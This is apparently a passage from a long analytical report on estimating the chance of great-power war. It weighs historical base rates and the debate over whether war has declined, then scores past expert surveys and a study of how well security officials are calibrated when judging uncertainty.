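The last figure is not believable because it assumes that the hazard has been constant since 1495. On that assumption, the same formula gives a chance of about 1 in 14,000 for the 73 years without a great-power war since Korea. Using only the record from 1816 to 1953, which has ten wars in 138 years, the chance is about 1%. Three of those ten wars came between 1938 and 1945, and treating them as one raises the chance to about 3%. Levy did a similar calculation in 1991 and, based on the previous five centuries, put the chance of 44 years without a great-power war at about 0.5%. The hazard has probably fallen, so the longer averages are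 too high for today.

Siverson and Ward disagree that the peace needs explaining. They find that long periods of peace between pairs of great powers are common. They calculate that about a third of the years pairs spent at peace between 1816 and 2000 belonged to runs of 42 years or more, the length they give the Cold War peace. This is a weak answer to Levy, because he asked how often *all* the great powers stay at peace with each other, which is much less likely than peace between one pair.

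Their other argument, about the number of pairs that could fight, is better. There were about 20 such pairs on average between 1871 and 1913, compared with about 12 between 1947 and 2000, so the earlier peace was arguably more impressive. They also add up the months that each pair spent at war. The total is 99 for 1947–2000, because three great powers fought China in Korea, compared with 78 for 1816–1913. If the number of pairs matters this much, the hazard fell partly because there were fewer great powers, and it could rise again as countries such as India join them.

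Wars that draw in all the great powers are much rarer. Siverson and Ward count only two since 1815, the world wars, and point out that 99 years passed between the end of the Napoleonic Wars and 1914. Two such wars in 211 years give an 11% chance of another in the next ten, and none in the 81 years since 1945 gives 6%. These are probably the closest historical comparisons for the Atlantic Council's question about a world war, although its definition also covers smaller conflicts. A world war can't be more likely than a great-power war of any size, so the 11% here and the 6% for all great-power wars, based on the years since 1953, can't both be right. The 11% depends on the years 1914–45 still being informative, while the 6% excludes them.

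### Has war declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for decline in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He collected statistics on many kinds of violence and found that each had fallen over the long run. According to Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel in *After the Hemoclysm*, his argument about war rested mainly on the long peace after 1945 and what he called the "New Peace" after the Cold War. Pinker admitted that "we will never really know which was the worst century" (quoted in *Organized violence as a never-ending story?*), and he considered a war with 100 million dead very unlikely but not astronomically so. By 2015, British and American military planners were nevertheless projecting further declines in war and citing only Pinker as their basis, according to Hoffman's *Foresight into 21st Century Conflict* (2016).

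Critics replied that a few very large wars cause most of the deaths, so several decades without one may just be luck. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 2,000 years of conflicts with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for rare and very large events. Since no war can kill more people than exist, they transformed the death tolls into a variable without an upper limit, fitted its tail, and converted the result back. This method implied an average death toll considerably higher than the recorded average, because the record is too short to contain the worst wars that could happen. They also found no trend in the time between large conflicts. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which includes a version of this work, focuses on conflicts with more than 50,000 deaths and describes the gaps between them as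 memoryless, meaning that the time since the last one does not help predict when the next will come. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods, concludes that a few decades of relative peace are not statistically meaningful.

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested more directly whether the long peace could be due to chance in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*. In each simulated history, he kept the starting dates of the 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003 but gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, but only five began between 1940 and 2003. Even so, 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as quiet as the one from 1940 to 2003.

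The long peace would need to last about another century from 2003 to stand out from chance in this test. Total peace would shorten that wait by only a few decades. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset put the wait at 100 to 140 years and accepted that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten it.

That missing information matters for great-power war. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, or about 5% to 6% per decade, which is nearly the same as the 6% for a great-power war of *any* size based on the years since 1953. Hardly any war could kill 16.6 million soldiers without great powers on both sides, so accepting both numbers would mean that almost every great-power war grows as large as the Second World War. Either the 6% for any great-power war is too low,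 or the model, which ignores who is fighting when it draws a war's size, overestimates the chance of the largest wars, or both.

*Only the Dead*, by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, measures how often wars start by counting clashes in which both sides used force, relative to the number of pairs of countries that could plausibly fight. This rate was higher during the Cold War than in any other period since 1800 except the world wars, and it fell only when the Cold War ended. Braumoeller said of the last 200 years, "I can find no downward trend in the incidence or deadliness of warfare" (Mershon Center, *What's preventing next world war?*). He told Popular Science that it would take about 150 years of peace to know whether war had declined (*Is War Really In Decline?*).

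Spagat and colleagues argue that the Correlates of War data make the nineteenth century look too peaceful, which hides any later decline. For that century, the data include a war between states only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so they contain no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. The researchers instead used Project Mars, a dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 with at least 500 battlefield deaths each. Until 1950, about 1.34 wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be below 1 in 10,000. For wars with more than the median of 4,178 deaths, about 40 would have begun and 28 did, and the chance of so few would be about 3%.

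For the largest wars their evidence is ambiguous, and some versions of the analysis even give some evidence against a decline. They also show that such tests are weak. If the rate of above-median wars had fallen by 30% after 1950, the test would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting it. So critics who find no significant change among large wars haven't shown that the risk has stayed the same. Clauset agrees that his results can rule out only a dramatic change.

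Researchers also disagree about whether to measure war deaths relative to world population. Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the decline of war*, replied to Clauset that the evidence tilts towards decline after 1950 when deaths are measured this way. Clauset objects that this treats a doubling of Canada's population as if it should increase the violence of a war in Yemen. His objection is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the causes of war have changed, but population does belong in a calculation of the average person's risk. This disagreement matters little for the chance that a great-power war *starts*, which is what the experts in these surveys estimate.

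Two papers from 2026 put the turning point around the middle of the twentieth century, but their evidence is less independent than it may seem. *Pi-Change* (2026) applies a method for finding sudden changes to the Correlates of War data on deaths and reports breaks at 1913 and 1946. However, its algorithm was set to expect breaks around 1914 and 1939, which partly determined the result. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) gives 1950 as the best estimate from battle deaths, with 1939 and 1965 also likely. It then adds data on how often certain words appear in print, assuming that word use and wars changed at the same time, which it acknowledges is a strong assumption.

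Newer evidence favours a decline in great-power war. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025) tests Levy's data and finds a sustained fall in the frequency of great-power wars in Western Europe, beginning well before 1945. Gat observes that the three longest periods of great-power peace all came after 1815, and that two of them ended before anyone had nuclear weapons. *Is War in Decline?* (2025), in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, accepts that great-power wars have become rarer since 1945 but doubts that war in general has, and calls some of the changes "somewhat superficial". Researchers still disagree, as Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues (2025) show in *Is the decline of war a delusion?*, an exchange among sixteen authors prompted by one of Gat's articles.

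Much of the dispute arises because people are measuring different things. Cirillo and Taleb, Clauset and Braumoeller all studied wars or clashes in general, only a small minority of which were between great powers. Their results are a good reason not to assume that a future great-power war would be small, but a weaker reason to think that such a war is as likely to begin now as it was in 1900. The record since 1945, with its range of 6% to 16%, seems a better starting point for estimating that likelihood than the longer records. But the finding about Western Europe is only partly reassuring, since none of the three countries usually counted as great powers today is in Western Europe.

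### Once a crisis has begun

These estimates are for an average decade, and a forecaster needs a different comparison during a confrontation. Adi Rao, a researcher at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, argues in *Revenge of the Experts* (2026) that the frequency of war among all pairs of countries is almost useless here, because most pairs, such as Indonesia and Bolivia, have nothing to fight about, and including them makes almost any warning look alarmist. He recommends asking how often crises turn into wars. The International Crisis Behavior project, which covers crises since the end of the First World War, counts a case as a crisis when leaders see a serious threat, have limited time to respond and face a real possibility of military hostilities.

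Roughly a quarter of the crises since 1945 involved no violence, a third involved minor clashes, another quarter involved serious clashes, and 17% reached full-scale war. Rao also reports how often different types of crisis led to serious clashes or war.

| Type of crisis | Share that led to serious clashes or full-scale war |
|---|---|
| Began with violence | 61% |
| Began with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation | 19% |
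| Began with a verbal, political or economic act | 23% |
| Leaders saw a threat to their country's existence | 69% |
| Leaders saw a lesser threat | 37% |

Crises that began with mobilisations or shows of force escalated no more often than crises that began with words or sanctions. Violence at the outset is a much more worrying sign, though part of the difference arises because a crisis that opens with an attack is already closer to counting as a serious clash.

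The 17% is for countries of every kind and is probably too high for great powers, which have had many confrontations since 1953 but no war. If great powers had ten crises in that time, then with a prior similar to the one used above, the chance that the next crisis leads to war would be about 5%. Ten is only an illustration, because the true number depends on what counts as a crisis.

The chance of war also depends on how likely a crisis is in the first place. Respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations' survey saw an even chance of a severe crisis over Taiwan involving the United States in 2026. Taken literally, and multiplied by the 17% chance of war per crisis, that would mean about an 8% chance of war that year. This is higher than the absence of great-power war since 1953 suggests for a whole decade. At 5% per crisis, the chance would be about 2%. A reader who finds even 2% too high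 for one year has another reason to doubt that respondents meant "even chance" literally, or that they had so grave a crisis in mind.

### Is the past still a guide?

A historian could object that these calculations rely on data from a world too different from that of 2026. Nuclear weapons have made a great-power war potentially suicidal, China's rise has changed the balance of power, and wars between states have returned in Ukraine, the Middle East and elsewhere.

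Nuclear weapons probably make leaders more cautious, but they can't explain a decline that began before 1945, and they don't rule out fighting. *The Scourge of War* (2026) notes that India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought a small war in 1999 and clashed again in May 2025. Because great powers have had nuclear weapons throughout the period since 1953, a forecaster who bases an estimate on those years has already taken the weapons' effect into account and shouldn't lower the estimate again, though one who starts from 1816 should lower it.

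Shifting power is a reason for a higher estimate. In *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2026, James Lindsay reports a conversation with the historian Odd Arne Westad, who sees troubling similarities with the years before the First World War, when decades of peace between the major powers and growing trade coincided with the rise of new powers and of nationalism. Westad adds that some people in 1914 thought that if war had to come, it had better come soon. Applied in 1914 to the 43 quiet years that Gat counts from 1871, the formula would have given a 10% chance of great-power war in the following decade with *a* at 0.5, or 19% with *a* at 1. Both figures are low for a decade that contained the First World War, but high enough to have been a reason for concern at the time.

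Historians chose the comparison with 1914 because a war followed, which weakens it as evidence. Estimating how much a rising power or growing nationalism adds to the risk also requires looking at periods that had these features and stayed peaceful.

Direct conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025, according to figures from the Peace Research Institute Oslo cited by Chaulia (2026). One of the researchers behind the 2025 data told OPB, in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026), that such conflicts had increased sharply over the past decade and that no single policy or leader could explain the increase. But some conflict counts include any clash with 25 battle deaths in a year, so the eight conflicts may not all be wars. The fighting in Ukraine can also be read in opposite ways, because it has brought Russia and NATO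 closer to war than they had been for decades but has shown that they can be on opposite sides of a very large war for years without their armies fighting each other.

In 2016, Hoffman criticised the idea that war was disappearing and judged that conflict between states would become more likely by 2035. The direction looks right so far, but he didn't say how much more likely, so we can't use his forecast to decide whether to raise a 6% estimate to 7% or to 30%.

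Rao answers such objections by starting from the base rate and adjusting it for the facts of the case. The adjustment is easy to quantify, because in the formula a decade with *k* times the usual hazard is equivalent to 10*k* ordinary years. If the coming decade is twice as dangerous as the average since 1953, the chance of a great-power war rises from 6% to 11% with *a* at 0.5. If it is three times as dangerous, the chance is 16%. Conversely, a forecast of 20% implies that the next decade is two to four times as dangerous as that average, depending on the choice of *a*. For a forecast of 40%, the multiple is between five and thirteen. Such a multiple is not impossible, but the average already includes the Cuban missile crisis and the rest of the Cold War, so anyone who proposes it should be able to say what has become so much worse.

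## What happened after past surveys of scholars and experts about war?

The years since 1945 suggest a 6% to 16% chance of great-power war in a decade. Experts who give a higher figure may have good reasons that a count of past wars cannot include, so their earlier forecasts are worth checking. Only a handful of surveys made forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Because the great powers have stayed at peace with each other since those surveys, most of the evidence comes from other wars, especially the one in Ukraine.

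### Two polls about Ukraine

The Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP), at the College of William and Mary, polls scholars of international relations at American universities. From 24 to 27 February 2014, just after Ukraine's president fled Kyiv, it asked them: "Will Russian military forces intervene in response to the political crisis in Ukraine?" About 900 of the 2,805 scholars it contacted replied. According to the political-science website Good Authority, 14% said yes. Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol on 28 February, the day after the poll closed.

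The model used earlier for the Atlantic Council's results, which assumes people say yes when they put the odds above 50%, converts a 14% share of yes answers to a median estimate of about 25%. Some of those who chose "don't know" may also have thought the odds were about even. The typical scholar may therefore have been less wrong than the 14% figure suggests, but a forecast of 25% still scores 0.56 when the event happens, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. According to Good Authority, intelligence agencies and pundits did little better.

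The website's analyst also had the anonymous individual answers. Specialists in security or in Russia and eastern Europe were somewhat more likely to be right. Scholars at the 25 top-ranked institutions did worst. Liberals, who emphasise international law and institutions, did poorly, and so did constructivists, who emphasise norms and ideas. Realists, who emphasise power, did better, and scholars who belonged to no school did slightly better still.

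Most of these differences involve very few people. Among liberals and constructivists, 15% of the 87 who studied international law or organisations expected the intervention, compared with 7% of the 150 who did not, or about 13 people against 10 or 11. Chance would produce such a gap about one time in twenty, and the analyst had compared many subgroups before finding it. Working at a top-25 institution and being a liberal each made a correct answer less likely, and these two effects held up better when he considered several characteristics at once. But this was only one event, and people who expect military intervention in every crisis would have looked like the best forecasters.

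TRIP asked about Ukraine again between 16 December 2021 and 31 January 2022, when Russian troops had massed near the border. It asked whether Russia would, within a year, use force against Ukrainian troops or in parts of Ukraine where it was not yet operating. Of 378 scholars, 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% did not know, as Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues report in *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (2022). The other respondents, assigned at random, answered a matching question about China and Taiwan, and 11% said yes and 69% said no. As a group, the scholars were clearly right about which danger was greater. Russia invaded on 24 February, while China held large exercises around Taiwan that year but did not attack it.

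They did not necessarily foresee the war that followed, though. Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* objects that the question did not ask about a full-scale invasion, so anyone who expected a limited operation in the east could say yes. It also finds the regional specialists unimpressive. Of the 60 in an early release of the data, 36 said yes, although the Washington Post had reported on 3 December that Russia was planning an offensive with 175,000 troops. This criticism is a little harsh, since Russia could have planned an invasion without having decided to carry it out. The objection to the wording is sound, however, so the 56% can't be counted as a majority who expected a full-scale invasion.

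The scholars also rated their confidence from 0 to 10, with a median of 6. These ratings could have provided something close to a probability, but the published tables combine the ratings of those who said yes and those who said no.

### Why experts doubted a full invasion

Most analysts who wrote about the crisis in English thought a full-scale invasion of Ukraine unlikely. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, examined expert forecasts from late 2021 until the invasion and found much the same argument in many of them: war would bring Russia heavy casualties, sanctions and isolation, which would weaken the regime at home, so Vladimir Putin would hold back. In one report, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, considered these consequences and judged him "very unlikely to launch an invasion". *Political Analysis or Fortune-Telling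 by Crystal-Ball*, a study of Western think tanks, also finds that few analysts saw the war coming, even though American and British news coverage contained signs of it.

The experts were right about the costs of the war, as The Moscow Times' *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict With Ukraine Would Never Happen* (2022) pointed out three weeks after it began. But they wrongly expected those costs to prevent it. Driedger and Polianskii give two reasons why the costs did not deter Russia. The Russian government had been taking greater risks in its military operations since the mid-2000s, and it was too confident that this one would go well. For instance, it seems to have overestimated Europe's economic dependence on Russia, and it left large reserves in Western institutions, where governments promptly froze them. Former officials have since described a system in which people told the leadership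 what they thought it wanted to hear.

Before the invasion, evidence of Russian caution was much easier to find than evidence of recklessness. Researchers had shown that Russia's elite had a lot of money to lose, that the regime cared above all about its own survival, and that it had tried to limit the backlash from earlier operations. Nobody had yet measured whether Russia was becoming more willing to take risks. Assassinations and cyberattacks abroad might have been signs that it was, but they were also consistent with a government that calculated coolly and expected to get away with them.

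The argument that Putin would not invade because of the costs depends heavily on the assumption that he sees those costs as the analyst does. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of invasion at 5% if he sees the costs as they do, and at 70% if he does not. The one who is 95% sure that he does should put the overall chance at about 8%, and the one who is only 60% sure should put it at 31%. They could agree on every detail of the sanctions and the fighting, so more research on those subjects would not have settled the question.

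Some analysts did state the assumption. Henry Hale, a specialist in Russian public opinion, thought the likely reaction in Russia might prevent an invasion, but only if Putin understood it. Driedger and Polianskii found that forecasts did better if they made their assumptions explicit and considered several causes at once. This is plausible and consistent with other research on forecasting, but their evidence is weak. They did not score the forecasts, and after a surprise a guarded forecast nearly always looks better than a confident one. They also chose the forecasts after the invasion, though they acknowledge that they too had thought it unlikely.

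The experts also greatly overestimated the Russian army and expected a quick victory, according to *The Russia-Ukraine War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. This error should have made them think an invasion more likely, because a quick war would do Russia less damage. The forecasters who nevertheless doubted the invasion were mostly thinking of sanctions and a long occupation.

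Experts writing in German seem to have done better. In *Caught off guard*, Michaels (2024) analysed publications by selected researchers at German think tanks and universities from 1 November 2021 to 23 February 2022, and found "a steady flow of timely, accurate and convincing warnings". Officials in Berlin told her they had not expected an open invasion because of its high costs, the same reasoning that misled the English-language analysts. Her findings make it hard to say that experts in general failed. But she studied a crisis that ended in war, so her results can't show how often the same researchers warn of wars that don't happen.

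### War between the United States and China by 2024

In autumn 2014, TRIP asked scholars how likely war between the United States and China was over the next decade, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 10 meant war would definitely occur. *TRIP Snap Poll III* (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues, 2015) reports 709 answers, with a median of 1 and a mean of 1.9. The decade ended in autumn 2024 without such a war. The Brier scores below treat each point on the scale as ten percentage points.

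| Forecast | Probability of war | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Individual scholars, average score | varies | 0.068 |
| Mean answer | 19% | 0.037 |
| Median answer | 10% | 0.010 |
| Constant forecast | 5% | 0.0025 |

The formula from the previous section, applied in 2014 to the 61 years without a great-power war since the Korean War, would have given about a 7% chance of war between any two great powers and scored 0.005. Since no such war occurred, the lowest forecast was bound to score best, so the order of the scores means little.

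Seventy people, a tenth of the sample, answered 5 or more and account for over half of the total penalty. Averaging the answers before scoring cancels some of these errors, and taking the median removes nearly all of their effect. The median is therefore a better summary of an expert survey on a rare event than the mean, which a few very high answers can double.

It is doubtful, though, that the scholars were giving probabilities. TRIP defined only the top of the scale. Someone who thought the chance of war was 3% had to choose between 0, which looks like "impossible", and 1, which would mean 10%. Just over half of the scholars chose one of these two. If a 1 meant something like 3%, the median scholar did about as well as anyone could have.

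Maliniak and colleagues also made a mistake in the published results, printing the same table twice under the question about China. One of the two questions must have been about Russia, because Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Our Survey Says…* (2015), a summary by the foundation that paid for the poll, reports that the scholars thought war with Russia more likely than war with China. The table may therefore show the answers about Russia. The scores are the same either way, since the United States went to war with neither country.

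Scanlon (2019), a former TRIP research assistant, checked some of the project's old polls in *A Look Back at Past Predictions*. In September 2015, scholars had rated the likelihood of a violent confrontation in the South China Sea within five years, and 72% had answered 5 or less. Scanlon read each point as 10% and counted this as a success because no such confrontation between the United States and China had occurred. That standard counts a scholar who gave a 50% chance as right, even though the same forecast would have been just as accurate if there had been a battle.

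### The PS21 survey and its misprinted averages

In 2015, the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank, asked 50 experts to estimate the percentage chance that various pairs of countries would fight within twenty years. The experts included current and former military officials, professors and insurance specialists. Peter Apps, the Reuters journalist who ran the project, reported a 40% chance for India and Pakistan, the highest of any pair, and 27% for Iran against the United States, Israel or the Gulf states.

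The best-known result was a 6.8% chance of a nuclear war that would kill more people than the Second World War. PS21 presented this as what the experts predicted "on average", but it is an unusual average, halfway between the survey's two figures for the question, 8.53% and 5%. Taking the midpoint also reproduces the figures Apps gave for India and Pakistan, for Iran, and for Japan and China, but for the United States and China it produces 14% rather than his 17%.

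The printed results also seem to swap the labels for means and medians. Rethink Priorities (2019), a research organisation, cites a median of 4.72% for a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia. The median of 50 answers is the midpoint between the two middle ones. Hardly anyone would give an answer like 4.72%, so the median is nearly always a round number, and 4.72% must be the mean. With the labels switched back, the estimates for fighting of any kind, nuclear or not, are as follows.

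| Pair | Mean | Median | Fighting by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 41% | 40% | 2019 and 2025 |
| Iran and the United States, Israel or Gulf states | 29% | 25% | 2025 and 2026 |
| NATO and Russia | 23% | 20% | None on this scale |
| Japan and China | 22% | 15% | None |
| United States and North Korea | 19% | 15% | None |
| China and India | 19% | 12.5% | Deadly border brawl in 2020 |
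| United States and China | 18% | 10% | None |
| Russia and China | 9% | 5% | None |

The two pairs ranked highest are the two that have clearly fought. A random ranking of eight pairs would put those two at the top only one time in 28. But this was not hard to predict. India and Pakistan had already fought several border wars, as Apps noted, and ranking the pairs by how often they had fought before would also have put India and Pakistan first.

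The probabilities also look reasonable so far. The means add up to 1.8 pairs fighting within twenty years, and two pairs have fought in the first eleven. If the survey closed now, the means would have a Brier score of 0.135. A forecaster who knew that two of the eight pairs would fight, but not which two, would give each pair 25% and score 0.188. Counting the brawl between Chinese and Indian soldiers as a third case narrows the gap, to 0.213 against 0.234.

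These results depend on a low threshold, because the questions set no minimum number of deaths. The fighting between India and Pakistan killed far fewer than 1,000 soldiers in either year. Iran reported that a little over 1,000 of its own people, many of them civilians, died in its twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. By the usual definition of war, only the larger Iran war of 2026 would be a strong case. The survey's forecasts for pairs of great powers run until 2035. If the three risks were independent, the median estimates for NATO and Russia, the United States and China, and Russia and China would imply about a 32% chance that at least one of these pairs fights by then.

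### A survey on nuclear weapons whose deadlines have all passed

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on security and the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) reports the answers of 85 of them, including former cabinet members and a former director of the CIA. Their median estimate for an attack with a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world was 10% within five years and 20% within ten, and the means were 16% and 29%. No such attack has happened since.

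The experts thought an attack with radioactive material was even more likely, and their median estimate was 40% over ten years. In 2009 the blog Arms Control Wonk joked that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to come true. The joke is unfair to any single estimate, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Lugar had also put the combined risk of a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical attack within ten years at up to 70%, and the experts can point to the sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, which killed hundreds of people. But they had rated a chemical attack much less likely than a radiological one, and no major radiological attack has occurred.

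Their forecasts of new nuclear powers are easier to judge, because the experts gave numbers of countries instead of probabilities. The median expert expected two more within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. There has been one at most, North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006. Of the 77 experts who answered the ten-year question, 69 expected at least two, as did 60 of the 63 who answered the twenty-year question, so nearly all of them guessed too high. The forecasts are not independent, since everyone had seen the same reports about Iran and North Korea, but this is still the clearest case of overestimation in any of these surveys.

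### The annual surveys

Nobody seems to have published a systematic scoring of the Council on Foreign Relations' Preventive Priorities Survey, although it has appeared every year since 2008 and each edition looks only twelve months ahead. The edition for 2020 shows what such a scoring might find. In November 2019 about 500 experts rated thirty contingencies, which Stares (2019) lists in *Preventive Priorities Survey 2020*. Five of those they gave an even chance involved a crisis or confrontation between states:

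| Contingency in 2020 | Did it happen? |
|---|---|
| Armed confrontation between Iran and the United States or an ally | Yes, in January |
| Severe crisis on the Korean peninsula | No |
| Armed confrontation in the South China Sea | No |
| Severe crisis between Russia and Ukraine | No |
| Severe military confrontation between India and Pakistan | No |

Some of these outcomes are matters of judgement, because "severe" has no definition. If the five contingencies were independent and each had an even chance, one or none would happen about 19% of the time, so such a result is only weak evidence that the ratings were too high. The experts rated just two contingencies as unlikely, a clash between Russia and NATO and a crisis over Taiwan, and neither happened.

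The more serious errors were in the choice of contingencies. The Council had dropped a conflict between China and India after the previous edition, and in June 2020 at least 24 soldiers died in a brawl on their border. The list also omitted a conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan, whose war that autumn killed thousands of soldiers. An earlier list had similarly omitted the 2014 fighting in eastern Ukraine. Stares (2014) lists it as a new contingency in *Preventive Priorities Survey 2015* and says that the violence that year had surprised many people, including policymakers. Scoring only the listed contingencies would miss all three cases.

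The ratings also do little to show which of the listed dangers is most likely. In the 2020 edition, respondents gave 28 of the 30 contingencies at least an even chance, and according to Stares they did so again for 2025 and 2026. The 2026 edition has still had some successes. Respondents thought American strikes on Venezuela were probable and gave renewed fighting between Iran and Israel an even chance, and both happened early in the year.

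The Council on Foreign Relations prepared the edition of its *Preventive Priorities Survey* for 2022 while Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine. This edition is harder to assess. In the summary on the survey's page, the Council emphasised humanitarian crises and gave less prominence to tensions with Russia, China and Iran. A year later, it wrote that many people had until recently considered a high-intensity war in Europe "unimaginable".

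The World Economic Forum's experts also had a limited early success. In January 2015 they ranked interstate conflict with regional consequences as the most likely global risk of the next ten years (World Economic Forum, *International Conflict Tops List of Global Risks in 2015*, 2015). Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine within that period. But Russia had already taken Crimea and was supporting the fighting in eastern Ukraine when the experts answered, so ranking such conflicts first did not take much foresight.

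It is too early to judge the Atlantic Council's surveys, because most questions in even the first edition will stay open until late 2032 unless the events happen sooner.

### Better at ranking dangers than at measuring them

TRIP's poll of 10–14 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, comes closest to testing discrimination and calibration together, because the same people rated several events with the same deadline. *TRIP Snap Poll 17 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) gives the scholars' ratings, from 0 to 10, of how likely Russia was to take each of several actions within a month if NATO did not impose a no-fly zone. The medians and means in the table are calculated from the report's counts.

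| Russian action | Median | Mean | Did it happen by mid-April? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive, deliberate strikes on Ukrainian population centres | 9 | 8.7 | Yes |
| Chemical or biological attack in Ukraine | 4 | 3.9 | Alleged but unconfirmed |
| Conventional attack on a NATO country | 2 | 2.3 | No |
| Nuclear attack in Ukraine | 1 | 1.9 | No |
| Nuclear attack on a NATO country | 1 | 0.9 | No |

The order was almost exactly right. The scholars did nearly as well on which countries would join NATO within five years. They gave Finland and Sweden a median of 6 and Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine a median of 2, and only Finland and Sweden have joined. On Taiwan, 7% expected China to use force within a year. The share was 4% among the 170 specialists on East Asia and 8% among the others. This suggests that expertise helped a little, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

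The levels are much less believable. Read as a probability, the median rating for a nuclear attack in Ukraine means a 10% chance in a single month. If the danger had stayed the same, the chance over a year would have been 72%, and 93% for a conventional attack on a NATO country. The first weeks of the war may well have been the most dangerous, so nobody was committed to those annual figures, but it is hard to believe that most scholars meant even the monthly ones. Fewer people rated the least likely events, perhaps because some skipped them instead of choosing 0. If every missing answer were counted as a 0, all the medians for NATO and nuclear attacks would be 2 or below, but the median for a nuclear attack in Ukraine would still be 1.

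Experts therefore seem to know a good deal about which conflicts are more likely than others, at least among the conflicts a survey lists. Much of this knowledge may just be that countries that have fought before are more likely to fight again. The surveys provide far less support for using the experts' numbers as probabilities. Lugar's respondents greatly overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, while PS21's estimates look about right so far.

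Most experts underestimated the chance that Russia would use force against Ukraine, both in February 2014 and before the full-scale invasion of 2022. Experts don't always exaggerate, then, so a forecaster can't simply divide every figure by two or three. They may overestimate the risk of a great-power war because, like a nuclear attack, it is rare and frightening. But they may also underestimate it, because the best argument against expecting such a war, as with the invasion of Ukraine, is that it would harm the attacker far too much.

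## How well do security practitioners judge uncertainty?

The war surveys with known outcomes contain too few questions to show whether their respondents tend to be overconfident or too ready to expect trouble. Other researchers have tested similar people on hundreds of questions, mostly about matters other than war. The largest test found military and civilian officials badly overconfident, while a study of Canadian intelligence reports found the analysts too cautious, so it matters a good deal which group the survey respondents resemble.

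### A test of 1,894 officials

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners between 2015 and 2023. All were attending one of four institutions that train senior officers and officials, such as the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. About three quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from places such as foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. More than 90% of most classes took part (Friedman 2025, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*), so he avoided the low response rates that make other surveys of officials hard to interpret.

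Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, which produced 63,130 judgments on more than 250 questions. Most statements were about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Friedman told the officials not to look up the answers.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman calls this overconfidence, meaning that their estimates were too far from 50% in either direction. An overconfident person can therefore underestimate a danger as easily as overestimate it.

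The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. About two thirds of them did worse than 0.250, and 16% did worse than they could have expected from picking probabilities at random. The statements they considered more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled it out. Answering 90% on statements that are true 57% of the time gives an average score of 0.354, compared with 0.245 for answering 57%. Moving all their answers closer to 50% would have improved the scores of 96% of the officials.

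Members of the public do about as badly. When 775 people recruited online took the same survey as one class at the National War College, statements they called 80% likely were true 55% of the time, the same as for the officials. In Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, Friedman said he had found similar biases among students and financial professionals. People do not seem to learn how sure to be from a career in security, perhaps because hardly anyone in the field has their judgments scored.

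A little training helped. In some classes, Friedman randomly chose about half of the officials to spend two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier classes had been. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the others. Nearly all of the improvement came from less extreme answers, which were on average 23 percentage points away from 50% instead of 28. The training improved the officials' calibration but hardly improved their discrimination, and they still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Friedman could test each class only once, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

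Only 2,546 of the judgments were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would agree to a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The officials were even more overconfident about these than about facts. This finding is weaker than the main one, because the forecasts may have been harder and because many officials answered the same questions. If a whole class expects a ceasefire and none comes, about a hundred forecasts are wrong because of a single event.

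Friedman describes the answers as intuitions rather than analysis, since officials spend far more effort on real decisions than on a classroom survey. He argues that the intuitions still matter because first impressions influence later analysis and leaders sometimes do little analysis. His example is the invasion of Iraq, which the Bush administration launched without testing its assumption that American forces could easily stabilise the country. The lack of effort matters less for judging war surveys, because most respondents to those surveys are probably giving intuitions too.

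### The pull of the statement in the question

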